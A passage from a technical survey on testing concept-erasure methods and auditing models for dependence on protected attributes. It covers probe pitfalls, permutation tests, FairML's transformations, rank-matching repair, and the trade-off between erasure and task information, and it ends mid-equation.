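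Counting successes out of all 39 language settings avoids the problem of missing settings. MANCE++ still brings 32 to the floor and Obliviator only 13, so missing settings don't explain MANCE++'s lead.

MANCE produces 60 versions of the vectors, one per round, and Avitan and colleagues appear to choose the best one using the same test examples on which they report its score. With 2,400 examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1 point. If the true leakage were 2 points in every round and the errors were independent, at least one of the 60 scores would fall within half a point of the floor about 98% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the rounds share test examples and resemble one another, but this choice probably contributed to some of the scores of exactly 0.0.

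### When a strong probe misleads

A large probe can fit patterns that exist only in the sample, so making the probe larger doesn't solve the problem. For example, a rule that gives each vector the label of the nearest training vector is always right on its own training data, even if the vectors are independent of Z, so high training accuracy is not evidence of leakage.

Low training accuracy is more informative. Akbari and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on the vectors that Obliviator produced, and its accuracy fell almost to chance even on the training examples. They take this as evidence that the two groups overlap, since such a network can usually memorise separate points. They warn that a flexible enough probe could fit any finite set of points in a high-dimensional space, so this check works only with a moderately flexible probe.

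Testing a probe on new texts prevents it from scoring well by simply memorising examples. But if the same people wrote the training and test texts, a large probe can still learn to identify each writer and predict their gender from that. This was a problem with the 2018 tweets, which came from only 436 people. Splitting the data by person, so that nobody's texts are in both sets, prevents it.

Taking the highest score from many probes also inflates the result. If the vectors contain no information about a balanced Z and ten probes make unrelated errors, the highest of their scores will average about 1.6 points above chance with 2,400 test examples and about 4.4 points above chance with 300. Choosing the best probe on a validation set and testing only that one removes the bias.

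Even a real leak may not matter for every purpose. If a large probe can predict gender from the vectors of people it wasn't trained on, the vectors still contain information about gender and aren't safe to release. But the later layers of the network may not be able to use that information, so a researcher who wants to know what a model relies on also has to check whether removing the information changes the model's output.

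### Accuracy and description length

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a probe can be, so it didn't show the difference between regions with 49% and 43% women in the earlier example. Log loss does show it. For each example, log loss in bits is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. If the two regions are equally large, the best prediction without the vectors has an average log loss of 0.9954 bits per person, and predicting the right share for each region lowers this to 0.9928.

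Minimum description length turns log loss into a measure of how much effort it takes to learn Z from the vectors. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the vectors, while only the sender knows the labels:

1. The sender transmits a small block of labels without using the vectors.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 90% costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 10% costs 3.3 bits.
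4. They retrain the probe and continue until the receiver has every label.

The total description length is small if a probe can learn Z quickly and accurately, so Saillenfest and Lemberger treat a larger total as a sign of better erasure. On the biographies, this measure reverses the ranking by accuracy. FaRM has a description length of 236.9 kilobits and a gender accuracy of 58.8%. LEOPARD with 50 dimensions has a shorter description length, 193.5 kilobits, although its gender accuracy of 54.1% is closer to the floor.

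LEOPARD's description length and its 54.1% probe accuracy may not be compatible. If the code covers the roughly 260,000 training biographies, it uses 0.75 bits per label. For a variable with two values, the best possible predictor's error rate is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. Some predictor must therefore be right at least 62% of the time, so the probes missed a good deal of the information. If the code covers far fewer labels, the description length is hard to interpret, because it may exceed the length of a code that ignores the vectors.

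The tweet dataset has 176,000 tweets split equally between two dialect labels, so sending every label without looking at the vectors takes 176 kilobits. The reported description lengths are well above that, at 335.8 kilobits for FaRM, 330.3 for KRaM and 309.0 for LEOPARD, which means the probes made many confident mistakes. Beyond 176 kilobits, a longer description reflects worse overfitting and doesn't indicate that an eraser removed more.

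### Permutation tests

A permutation test needs no trained probe. The auditor compares HSIC for the real labels with its values for shuffled ones. With 999 shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one)/1000.

If the vectors are independent of Z, the real labels are one more random ordering, so the chance that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any kernel and any sample size, provided the examples are independent of one another and the auditor didn't use them to fit the eraser.

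The HSIC test guarantees only a limit on the rate of false alarms. Its ability to detect a real leak depends on the kernel and the number of examples. An eraser trained to minimise HSIC with one bandwidth has been optimised to pass the test at that bandwidth, so an auditor should also try others.

A small p-value does not show how large the leak is. Suppose someone can use the vectors to guess a balanced variable correctly 51% of the time. A suitable test would usually miss this leak with 1,000 examples and almost always detect it with 100,000. Permutation tests are therefore best for checking whether any dependence remains, and probes for estimating how much of it a predictor can use.

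### Why a good linear probe doesn't make linear erasure sufficient

Linear probes can read much of what language models encode. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), Michael Li and Nishant Subramani found that linear probes can read inflection, such as tense and number, throughout a network. Linear probes can also read a word's dictionary form in the early layers, but non-linear probes have a growing advantage in later layers. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of probe is called the linear separability gap.

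A small gap in accuracy between linear and non-linear probes does not show that linear erasure will be enough, because a variable can be present in both linear and non-linear form. Suppose one feature equals Z and a separate feature has standard deviation 1 or 3 depending on Z. Both kinds of probe start with perfect accuracy, so the gap is zero. LEACE then removes all the information about Z from the first feature and leaves the second unchanged. Afterwards, a logistic regression does no better than a constant prediction, but a non-linear probe is right 74% of the time.

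The same thing happened with the GloVe words mentioned earlier. A linear classifier had 100% accuracy before INLP, and a small neural network still had 85% afterwards. The gap before erasure shows how easy the variable is to read, so an auditor has to measure the gap again on the erased vectors to find out whether linear removal was enough.

### A procedure for testing an eraser

The following steps address the failures above. They assume the removed variable is categorical. If it is continuous, the probes should also predict functions of it, such as its square or its distance from the mean.

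1. Split the data by person, or by whatever else could link two examples. Use separate parts to fit the eraser, train the probes, choose between probes and run the final test. For a balanced variable with two values, detecting a leak of 1 point takes about 10,000 final test examples, because the standard error is then half a point.
2. Compare the group means on examples that the eraser hasn't seen. This checks the linear guarantee directly and shows how much sampling error remains.
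3. Standardise the erased vectors and train several kinds of probe: a logistic regression, neural networks of different sizes, support vector machines with narrow and wide kernels, and a method based on decision trees. Try several learning rates and train until the validation loss stops improving.
4. Check that the probes can detect a weak signal. Add a feature with a small, known difference in spread between the groups to the erased vectors, and confirm that at least one probe finds it. If none does, a score at the floor means very little.
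5. Choose the best probe on the validation data and use the final test set once. Report log loss in bits as well as accuracy, and compare both with the best constant prediction.
6. Repeat the entire search with shuffled labels at least 20 times. The resulting scores show what the same procedure finds when there is nothing to find.
7. Run a permutation test with HSIC on unseen examples, using several bandwidths that the eraser didn't train against. Take the largest standardised value across the bandwidths, and do the same for each shuffle, so that trying several doesn't raise the rate of false alarms.
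8. Transform the erased vectors and probe them again. Useful transformations include reducing the number of dimensions, applying another eraser, and inverting the map if it has an inverse. None of these can add information about Z as long as they don't use its test labels, so if a score rises by more than chance allows, the higher score is the better estimate of the leak.
9. Plot utility against leakage for the whole range of settings, with every run shown. Count a setting in which the eraser exceeds the damage limit as a failure instead of dropping it from the average.
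10. State the result as a lower bound: "the best of these probes, trained on this many examples, beat the floor by this much". A different probe or a larger training set may recover more.

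## How do feature transformations decide what an audit of a black-box model finds?

People outside a company can usually see only its model's inputs and outputs, not its internal vectors. They can still run a black-box audit by changing the inputs and observing how the outputs change. To measure how much the model depends on an attribute z, such as age or gender, the auditor uses an eraser to remove information about z from the inputs and records how much the outputs change. If the eraser leaves some dependence on z in the altered inputs, the model can still use it, which would make the audit score too low.

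Deleting the column that records z can leave its influence in place, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, give the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used the postcode, which is closely linked to race in a segregated city. They call this indirect influence. To detect it, an auditor has to remove information about race from the postcode too, while keeping the postcode's other information.

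### How FairML works

FairML is a Python toolbox that Julius Adebayo developed at MIT. Adebayo and Kagal describe its main method as two algorithms. The removal algorithm takes one attribute out of the data:

1. Delete the column for z.
2. Make every other column orthogonal to z, using the projection formula given earlier.

The ranking algorithm applies this to each attribute in turn:

1. Measure the model's performance on the original data, as accuracy or mean squared error.
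2. Combine the data with non-linear transformations of the attribute, such as logarithms, polynomials and exponentials.
3. Run the removal algorithm on the result.
4. Measure the model's performance again. The attribute's score is the absolute difference between the two measurements.

As mentioned earlier, the transformations are meant to catch non-linear dependence.

A score based on performance can miss a change in the outputs. Suppose removing gender turns 100 correct decisions into mistakes and corrects 100 others. Accuracy stays the same, so the score is 0, even though 200 people received a different decision. Adler and colleagues avoid this with a measure called consistency, which compares the new outputs with the model's original outputs instead of the true answers. The worked examples below do the same, using the mean squared change in the output as the score.

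### What happens to the transformations?

The instruction to "combine" the data with the transformations is ambiguous. It could mean that the auditor makes every other input orthogonal to z and also to z², log z and so on, which would remove some nonlinear dependence on z. Or it could mean that the auditor adds the transformations as extra columns, which the removal algorithm then makes orthogonal to z alone. The original inputs would then be the same as without the transformations, and a model that takes seven inputs couldn't accept the extra columns.

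Taken literally, the pseudo-code describes extra columns, because the removal algorithm projects out only one attribute. *FairML* (Adebayo, 2016), the thesis behind the toolbox, repeats the pseudo-code and adds that the data go into an "expanded basis" of polynomials, logarithms, exponentials, sines, cosines and products of two features, so that the method can learn how significant these are. This also suggests extra columns, which would need a model trained on the larger table.

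In the thesis, users can choose which functions to include, but the documentation of the released package doesn't show such a choice. Pretto's *Inclusive Machine Learning* lists seven arguments for the audit function, including one that turns on a check for interactions between features, but none that selects transformations. The README, as reproduced by the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, doesn't mention one either. Adebayo's blog post *FairML* (Fast Forward Labs, 2017) says that the toolbox handles non-linear dependence with "a basis expansion and a greedy search" and refers readers to a chapter of the thesis, which lists the functions but doesn't describe a search. Users who need more than a linear audit should therefore test the package on data with a known curved dependence before relying on it.

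Adebayo's simulations don't test this either. The simulated models were weighted sums of 20 to 30 independently drawn inputs. Projection therefore had almost nothing to remove, and non-linear transformations couldn't add anything because the models were linear. The main finding was that rankings improved by 15% when FairML could query the model directly instead of training a stand-in for it.

### The bank with 400,000 customers

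Adebayo and Kagal demonstrate FairML on data from 400,000 customers of a large European bank, including the credit limit the bank's model gave each customer. The thesis lists the inputs as income, age, assets, marital status, gender, employment status and education. It also audits the bank's predictions of who would default on a loan.

Gender came last in the combined ranking for both models. Adebayo concludes that an analyst using FairML would "absolve the bank of any wrongdoings". The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion, for three reasons.

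Adebayo had the inputs and recorded outputs of the bank's models, and probably didn't query the models themselves. In such cases, FairML trains its own model to imitate the original, so the audit misses any pattern that the imitation fails to reproduce.

FairML's scores are also relative, scaled so that the most important input, here income, gets 100. A short bar for gender means that gender matters much less than income, but gender could still change a credit limit by a lot of money. The charts can't show how much a woman's credit limit would change if the bank's model ignored everything related to gender.

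One of the four ranking methods in the toolbox, mRMR, gave gender a negative score. mRMR takes the mutual information between an input and the output and subtracts the input's average mutual information with the inputs already selected. The negative score therefore means that gender overlaps more, on average, with those inputs than with the output. Adebayo misinterprets it as a negative effect on the bank's model. Part of the overlap is trivial, since "male" and "female" are separate columns and each determines the other. The rest could come from inputs that stand in for gender, which is a reason to investigate further.

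### A dependence that appears and disappears

A small example shows how much the choice of transformations matters. Let z take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often. The model's only input is w = z², and its output is w. Since z completely determines the output, an audit should find that z has a large effect.

The five values of w are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, with mean 2 and variance 2.8. The auditor regresses w on a list of transformations of z, with an intercept, and replaces w with the residual plus the mean of w. The score is the mean squared change in the output, which here equals the variance that the regression explains.

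| Transformations of z in the regression | Audit score |
|---|---|
| z | 0 |
| z and z³ | 0 |
| z and its absolute value | 2.57 |
| z and z² | 2.8 |

Adding z³ doesn't help, because positive and negative values of z still cancel. The absolute value explains 92% of the variance because it closely resembles z², the correct function. With z² in the list, w becomes 2 for everyone and the audit finds the whole effect. An auditor who stopped at the first or second row would have reported that the model doesn't depend on z.

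Now let w be z multiplied by a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the model output w². The output is still z². But for any function g,

E[w g(z)] = E[sign] × E[z g(z)] = 0,

because the sign is independent of z and averages 0. Every regression of w on transformations of z therefore has coefficients of 0, and every audit of this kind gives a score of 0, however long the list.

Even if the auditor regressed w on every possible function of z, the regression would subtract only E[w | z], the average of w at each value of z, which is already 0 everywhere in this example. The size of w does depend on z, but the regression would detect this only if the auditor transformed w as well. Independence requires every function of w to be uncorrelated with every function of z. An audit checks only the pairs on its list, so a score of 0 means only that there is no dependence of the kinds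 on that list.

An auditor who knows z for every person can detect both dependences by comparing the outputs with z, without altering any inputs. In both examples, the output averages 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 at the five values of z. This check is much easier than removing z from many inputs, because it involves only two variables. But it can't replace the altered-input audit, because two influences may cancel. For example, if a model adds points for age and subtracts the same number for an input that stands in for age, its outputs won't depend on age, even though the model uses age both directly and through that input.

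### Correlated transformations have to go together

Removing z and then z³ one after the other doesn't remove both. For an input w = z³ with the same five values of z, projecting out z leaves z³ − 3.4z, which is uncorrelated with z. Projecting z³ out of that remainder subtracts 0.11z³. Because z³ is correlated with z, this second step partly undoes the first, and the result has a correlation of −0.33 with z.

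A single regression on z and z³ together removes all of w, as it should. Repeating the two separate steps many times would gradually reach the same answer, but one joint regression is simpler. The same applies to any correlated transformations, such as age, age squared and the logarithm of age.

### Long lists find dependence that isn't there

A long list of transformations can also make a score too high. Even if an input has nothing to do with z, a regression on m transformations explains m/(n − 1) of its variance on average in a sample of n people, because it fits chance patterns. This share is 0.01% with 50 transformations and the bank's 400,000 customers, but 17% with 20 transformations and the 118 people in a set of firefighters' exam results that Feldman and colleagues used.

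In an extreme case with five people who all have different values of z, the transformations z, z², z³ and z⁴ can fit any five numbers exactly. The audit would then attribute every input entirely to z, even random inputs.

The auditor can see how much of a score is due to chance by shuffling z among the people and repeating the audit. Any score that remains comes from overfitting. Fitting the regression on separate data doesn't remove this error by itself, because chance patterns in the fitted coefficients still change the inputs and therefore the outputs.

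### Inputs the model has never seen

In the first worked example, projection sets w to 2 for everyone, although the model had only received 0, 1 or 4. A model that returns its input would return 2, as it should. But a neural network trained on the three original values could return almost anything, and the audit would count the resulting change in output as dependence on z.

Realistic data have the same problem. Suppose income rises by $1,000 for each year of age and the average age is 45. Removing age subtracts $25,000 from the income of a 70-year-old. If that person earned $15,000, the model receives an income of −$10,000.

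Projection can also change an input too little to affect the model's decisions. Suppose a bank approves everyone who owns a home, and home ownership is 60% in one group and 40% in another group of equal size. If home ownership is coded as 0 or 1, removing group membership shifts each value up or down by 0.1, so the values become −0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.1. The dependence between home ownership and group is linear, and the projection removes all of it. But a decision tree that splits at 0.5 makes the same decisions as before, so the audit score is 0 even though the approval rates are 60% and 40%.

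Because FairML's formula omits centring, as noted earlier, an attribute can also get a high score just for being common. Suppose 90% of the people in a data set have z = 1, and an unrelated input, weekly working hours, averages 40 in both groups. The formula subtracts 40 hours from everyone with z = 1, so 90% of people appear to work around zero hours and the model's outputs change a great deal. If only 1% had z = 1, the same subtraction would affect only 1% of people.

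Pretto trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and audited it with FairML. Being white and being from the United States appeared important, although SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, had not ranked them highly. Pretto suggests that SHAP missed their effect because they are correlated with other features. But both attributes are true of most people in the data, so the missing centring could produce the same ranking if FairML uses the formula as printed.

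The same doubt applies to Fast Forward Labs' demonstration, which audited a logistic regression that imitates COMPAS, a system US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Being African American had the second-highest score, 0.23, after the number of prior offences, at 0.36. Fast Forward Labs says this result strengthens the case for bias in COMPAS, but notes that it audited only the imitation.

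### Matching ranks instead of subtracting

The repair method of Feldman and colleagues avoids several of these problems. It replaces each value with the value at the same rank in a common "median" distribution. Unlike a regression, it doesn't need a list of functions of the input, because it equalises the input's whole distribution across groups. It also keeps people in the same order within their group. The method is still in use, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a catalogue of methods for reducing bias, describes a version in the AIF360 toolkit that accepts only attributes with two values.

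Adler and colleagues turned the repair into an audit called gradient feature auditing. They repair every other input with respect to the audited attribute, run the unchanged model on the result and measure the loss in accuracy or consistency. It is called "gradient" because they do this in ten steps, from no repair to full repair. For a categorical input, such as home ownership, they take the median share of each category across groups and move just enough people between categories for each group to match it. In the bank example, this changes the input for 10% of people, always to a valid value, and the decision tree's approval rates become equal at 50%.

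The repair also detects the dependence in both worked examples. When w = z², everyone in a group with the same z has the same w. The median of the groups' values, 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, is 1, so the repair sets w to 1 for everyone. When w has a random sign, the repair sets w to −1 for the lower half of every group and +1 for the upper half, so w² is 1 for everyone. The score is 3.8 in both cases. The variance of the output accounts for 2.8 of this, and the fall in the average output from 2 to 1 accounts for the rest.

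### The choice moves into the bins

Rank matching needs groups, so Adler and colleagues divide a numerical attribute such as age into bins. Choosing the bins is another form of choosing transformations, because the audit can detect only differences between bins. Suppose the bins for z are negative, zero and positive. In the example with w = z², the negative and positive groups each contain equal numbers of 1s and 4s, so the repair changes w only for people with z = 0. The score drops from 3.8 to 1.7, even though w still distinguishes z = ±1 from z = ±2.

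Adler and colleagues choose the bins with the Freedman–Diaconis rule, which sets their width from the spread of the attribute and the number of people. The rule produces narrower bins in larger samples, which helps, but the width doesn't depend on how the model uses the attribute.

Small bins also lead to overfitting. In one test by Adler and colleagues, the data had 6,000 rows and five columns. Three of the columns were versions of the row number, which determined the class, and another was random. Removing any of the three informative columns lowered accuracy to about 50%, as it should. But removing the random column also lowered a decision tree's accuracy, from 100% to 96%. They say this is to be expected, because random numbers identify individual rows and an overfitted model could use them. That can't explain the drop, since the tree had a single split and used only the row number.

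Chance differences between bins are a better explanation. If the random numbers are uniform, the rule gives about 13 bins of roughly 155 test rows each. By chance, the number of rows from each class in a bin will typically differ from half the bin's total by about five. The repair removes this imbalance by moving about five rows per bin across the tree's threshold, which changes about 3% of the predictions. This audit therefore gives an irrelevant attribute a score of 3 or 4 points, and auditors need to know that figure before they interpret a small score.

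### What repairing one feature at a time misses

Adler and colleagues define an attribute as removed when no function can predict it from the remaining inputs together. Their procedure repairs each input separately, so they acknowledge that it may not remove all of the attribute's influence. In the earlier example with two random signs, each sign is independent of z, so the repair changes neither. A model that multiplies the signs outputs z exactly, but its audit score is 0.

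The method still handles proxies that work individually, whereas randomising one input at a time does not. The census data record education twice, as a category and as a number. When Adler and colleagues removed either version, a decision tree kept 65% of its original decisions. Under an earlier method by Henelius and colleagues, which randomises inputs, the tree kept 98% or 92%, because it could still use the other version. The tree kept 92% of its decisions when Adler and colleagues removed race and 87% when they removed sex.

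The auditor can test whether information about z remains by trying to predict z from the repaired inputs. Feldman and colleagues use such a test to certify data as free of disparate impact, with a threshold based on the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule, a hiring process is suspect if women's hiring rate is at most 80% of men's. Suppose an employer hires 40% of women and 50% of men, which is exactly at the limit. Someone who guesses "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone else is wrong about 40% of the women and 50% of the men, an average error rate of 45%. So if every predictor of gender has an average error above 45%, no process that uses the same data and hires at least 40% of women can break the rule. In general, the error threshold is 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of women hired.

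The certificate is valid only if the auditor has found the best possible predictor. Feldman and colleagues describe the test with a linear support vector machine, which would miss the two signs completely. They point out that a better classifier makes the test more sensitive.

### Learning the transformation

Instead of choosing transformations, Marx, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Influence*, train a neural network to find them. For each attribute z, their audit has three steps:

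1. Train a conditional autoencoder like the one described earlier, which rebuilds the inputs from a code and z, but use an adversary instead of HSIC to keep z out of the code.
2. Attach the decoder to the front of the audited model. The combined model takes the code and z as its inputs.
3. Use SHAP to measure how much z directly affects the combined model's output.

If the code contains nothing about z, any input that stands in for z must get that information from z itself, through the decoder. Indirect influence on the original model therefore becomes direct influence on the combined model. The encoder can combine several inputs, so the audit isn't limited to one feature at a time. The audit also gives a score for each person and can handle images, which Adler and colleagues' method can't. Because the decoder learns to rebuild real inputs, it should produce fewer impossible ones.

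Marx and colleagues tested the audit on a model that outputs x + y, where x and y are random numbers between 0 and 1. The data also contained 2x, x², 2y, y² and some noise columns, none of which the model used. With an exact, hand-built encoder and decoder, the audit correctly assigned the same influence to x, 2x and x² and none to the noise. With trained networks, the pattern was similar but less even, and the noise columns appeared to influence some individual predictions.

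This is a weak test of non-linear dependence. For numbers between 0 and 1, x² explains 94% of the variance of x in a linear regression, so ordinary projection would also have detected most of the effect. A range of −1 to 1 would have made the test stronger, because x and x² would have been uncorrelated.

### Where a learned audit can fail

Marx and colleagues give three error measures that help show when an audit is unreliable. Reconstruction error compares the rebuilt inputs with the originals, and prediction error compares the model's outputs on the two. Disentanglement error is the adversary's mean squared error divided by the variance of z. A value below 1 means the adversary can partly predict z from the code, so the audit may have missed some of z's influence.

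In a test on small images of squares, ellipses and hearts, the audited model had to recognise hearts. The audit correctly identified shape as the only important factor, but gave it a much smaller influence than expected. Prediction and disentanglement errors were both high. On the census data, the audit attributed more influence to sex than SHAP did when applied directly to the model. Its scores also varied more between features than those from Adler and colleagues' method, most of which were close to zero. Marx and colleagues count this variation as an advantage, but the true influences aren't known for these data, so the comparison doesn't show which audit is more accurate.

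The code can still contain information about z when the disentanglement error is 1. In the first worked example, the model's only input is w = z². Suppose the encoder copies w into the code. As explained earlier, a network that predicts z with squared error can't detect this dependence, so the disentanglement error is exactly 1. The decoder can rebuild w perfectly without using z. All three measures look ideal, but changing z has no effect on the output, so the audit gives a score of 0.

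The networks could also have learned a code without w and a decoder that squares z, and the audit would then have found the whole effect. Both solutions score equally well on the training objective. An adversary that predicts functions of z, or treats its values as separate categories, would rule out the misleading one. So a learned audit also depends on a list of transformations of z, and with squared error that list contains only z itself.

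Even a code that is completely independent of a variable doesn't settle how large the variable's influence is. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, the code was independent of gender, but changing the gender in the decoder switched everyone's profession. Rank matching would switch only 80% of the women, which is enough to give them the same mix of professions as the men, from 90% nurses to 10%. An audit with the independent code would therefore change more people's professions than necessary. The right answer depends on what would really have happened to each person if their gender had been different, which the data don't show.

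### Choosing and checking the transformations

The failures above suggest some rules for an auditor who has to choose:

1. If z is a category, give each category its own column, as explained earlier, and put the effort into transforming the other inputs.
2. If z is a number, include functions that treat positive and negative deviations alike, such as the squared distance from the mean, as well as ones that rise or fall steadily. Narrow bins cover both, provided each bin contains enough people.
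3. Choose the list before seeing any scores. An auditor who tries many lists and reports one can produce almost any result.
4. Centre the data and remove all the transformations in one regression.
5. Use rank matching for inputs whose spread or shape depends on z, and for yes-or-no inputs, which should stay yes or no.
6. Run the probe tests from the previous section on all the altered inputs together. If a probe succeeds, the audit score could be too low.
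7. Check whether the altered inputs are plausible. If a classifier can easily tell them from real ones, part of the score may be the model's reaction to strange data.
8. Audit a model with a known answer on the same data, for example one that outputs the square of an input related to z. If the audit misses this dependence, it can't rule out a similar one in the real model.
9. Shuffle z and repeat the whole audit many times, then report the real score next to the shuffled ones, along with the list of transformations.

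## What if the variable is tied to the task the representation serves?

Most of the surgeons in the biographies are men, so a vector that reveals someone's profession also reveals something about their gender. An eraser that removes all information about gender must therefore remove some information about profession too. For linear erasure, He and colleagues prove that if the task label is associated with Z, and the erased vectors are uncorrelated with Z but still carry a linear signal for the task, then the vectors must reveal information about Z among people who share a task label.

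### Why the two goals conflict

Let W be the task label, 0 or 1, and measure its association with Z by

β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0).

Take the earlier imaginary dataset with equal numbers of men and women, in which 90% of the men are surgeons and 90% of the women are nurses. With Z = 1 for men and W = 1 for surgeons, β is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose one feature is 1 for every surgeon and 0 for every nurse. It reveals nothing about gender beyond what the profession reveals, but it averages 0.9 for men and 0.1 for women, so it isn't linearly guarded. Residualising on gender raises the women's values by 0.8 relative to the men's. Up to a constant, the result is:

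| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 0 | 0 |
| Female surgeon | 1 | 1.8 |
| Female nurse | 0 | 0.8 |

Both genders now average 0.9. But within each profession the women's values are 0.8 higher than the men's, so anyone who knows a person's profession can infer their gender from the value, which the original feature didn't allow. The task has also become harder, because a male surgeon's value is now only 0.2 above a female nurse's.

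The proof of the general result follows the same arithmetic. Suppose the average of some linear score depends only on W, and is g₁ when W = 1 and g₀ when W = 0. The score's averages in the two groups of Z then differ by

β(g₁ − g₀).

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score is useless for the task. So the average of any linear score that is still useful must depend on Z within at least one class of W.

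The same conflict appears in the covariances. Write q for the share of people with W = 1, c₀ and c₁ for the covariances between the erased vectors and Z within the two task classes, m₀ and m₁ for the average erased vectors in those classes, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ for the shares with Z = 1. If the overall covariance with Z is zero,

(1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ = −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

If W and Z are associated and the task classes still have different means, the right-hand side is non-zero, so at least one of c₀ and c₁ must be non-zero too.

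Full independence leads to the same conflict. If the erased vectors are independent of Z, the argument applies to the average of every bounded function of a score, not just the average of the score itself. Any score that depends on W must then also depend on Z within at least one class of W. Research on fair classification had already established this version by showing that two fairness conditions, independence and separation, are incompatible.

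When β is zero, a conflict need not arise, but independence still doesn't guarantee that Z stays hidden from someone who knows W. In the earlier example, the erased value is one bit that records only whether W and Z differ. This bit is independent of Z, but anyone who also knows W can work out Z from it. The bit is also independent of W, so the danger arises only if the recipient learns W from another source, such as labels supplied with the vectors.

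### What linear erasure costs the task

He and colleagues also derive a formula for the cost. It uses AUROC, here the probability that a random person with W = 1 scores higher than a random person with W = 0. Assume that the scores are normal with the same variance in all four combinations of W and Z, and that the task classes are Δ standard deviations apart within each group of Z. The AUROC within a group is then Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. For a positive β, linear guardedness changes the AUROC between groups to

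- Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2) for pairs that follow the association, such as a male surgeon and a female nurse
- Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2) for pairs that go against it, such as a female surgeon and a male nurse.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the AUROC within each group is 0.90. Then Δ/√2 is 1.28, and the AUROC between groups is Φ(0.64) ≈ 0.74 for pairs that follow the association and Φ(1.92) ≈ 0.97 for pairs that go against it. The loss outweighs the gain because pairs that follow the association are more common. If both variables are balanced, 56% of all pairs follow the association and 6% go against it. The overall AUROC falls from 0.90 to about 0.81.

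A data owner can make this estimate from β and the within-group AUROCs before erasing anything. The estimate applies only to linear classifiers. After erasure, a non-linear classifier may still be able to use task information that a linear classifier cannot.

### What common audits miss

Someone who knows W can guess Z without seeing any vectors. He and colleagues call this imputation, and its AUROC is

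1/2 + |β|/2,

or 0.75 when β is 0.5. No eraser can prevent imputation by someone who already has the task label. Conditional leakage is what the vectors add, namely any dependence on Z among people with the same W.

Two common audits can miss conditional leakage. The first trains a linear probe on the erased vectors and checks that it scores at chance, but LEACE guarantees this on the data used to fit it. The second checks that an attacker who uses the vectors scores no better than one who knows only W. A higher score proves conditional leakage, but leakage is still possible without one.

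In the table of nurses and surgeons, for example, the best linear score ranks a random man and a random woman correctly 81% of the time, compared with 90% for profession alone. The erased feature passes this audit even though it reveals gender completely within each profession. (A non-linear attacker could tell the four values apart without knowing the profession, but noise would blur them in real vectors.)

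The remedy is to give the attacker W and measure the AUROC for Z separately within each task class. If the association is strong, the ordinary AUROC gives little weight to comparisons within a class, because pairs from the same task class make up at most 1 − |β| of all the pairs it compares. An auditor should report the AUROC for each class as well as the average, since the average can hide a leak in a small class.

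### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to protect the task with a linear eraser. Their paper calls it SPLICE, and later work calls it SPLINCE. Let c be the covariance of X with Z, as before, and d its covariance with W. Among the matrices P that satisfy

Pc = 0 and Pd = d,

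SPLINCE chooses the one that changes the vectors least in mean square. LEACE imposes only the first condition.

When W and Z are both binary and the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, the solution takes a simple form. Let ẑ be the linear prediction of Z that LEACE uses, and ŵ = d·Σ⁻¹(x − E[X]) the corresponding prediction of W. Then

r = ẑ − (Cov(ẑ, ŵ)/Var(ŵ)) ŵ,

e(x) = x − (c/Var(r)) r.

Here r is the part of the predicted Z that is uncorrelated with W, so subtracting a multiple of r can't change the covariance with W. If c and d are parallel, r is zero and no solution exists. Replacing r with ẑ in the second line gives LEACE's formula.

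A second theorem in the same paper shows that any two projections that send the same directions to zero lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is retrained after each one without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). This is because an invertible linear map turns one set of erased vectors into the other. SPLINCE, LEACE and SAL all send the same directions to zero, so the choice between them matters only if the classifier is regularised or the later layers stay fixed.

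A language model's layers are normally fixed. Holstege and colleagues tested whether Llama models could stop using stereotypes about professions, such as plumbers being men, but keep using facts, such as a waitress being a woman. They measured how much a one-point rise in a profession's stereotype or factual score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she".

| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
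|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE did, but the effect still rose by more than half in one model and fell by almost a third in the other. Preserving a covariance evidently doesn't preserve how a model uses it. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, and they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

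SPLINCE can't avoid conditional leakage when Z and W are associated. It removes the representation's overall covariance with Z and keeps its covariance with W, so by the equation above, some covariance with Z must remain within at least one task class.

### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues propose changing the target instead. Task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, removes the covariance with Z within each task class and allows the overall covariance that the task itself creates. With M for the whitening matrix, because W now stands for the task, the eraser is

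e(x) = x − M⁺QM(x − E[X]).

This is LEACE's general formula with a different Q. Let a₀ and a₁ be the covariances between the original vectors and Z within the two task classes. In LEACE, Q projects onto the single direction Mc, and in TC-LEACE it projects onto the directions Ma₀ and Ma₁. On the data used for fitting, no linear score then has a different average for the two values of Z within a task class. The overall covariance that remains is

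Cov(e(X), Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(e(X), W),

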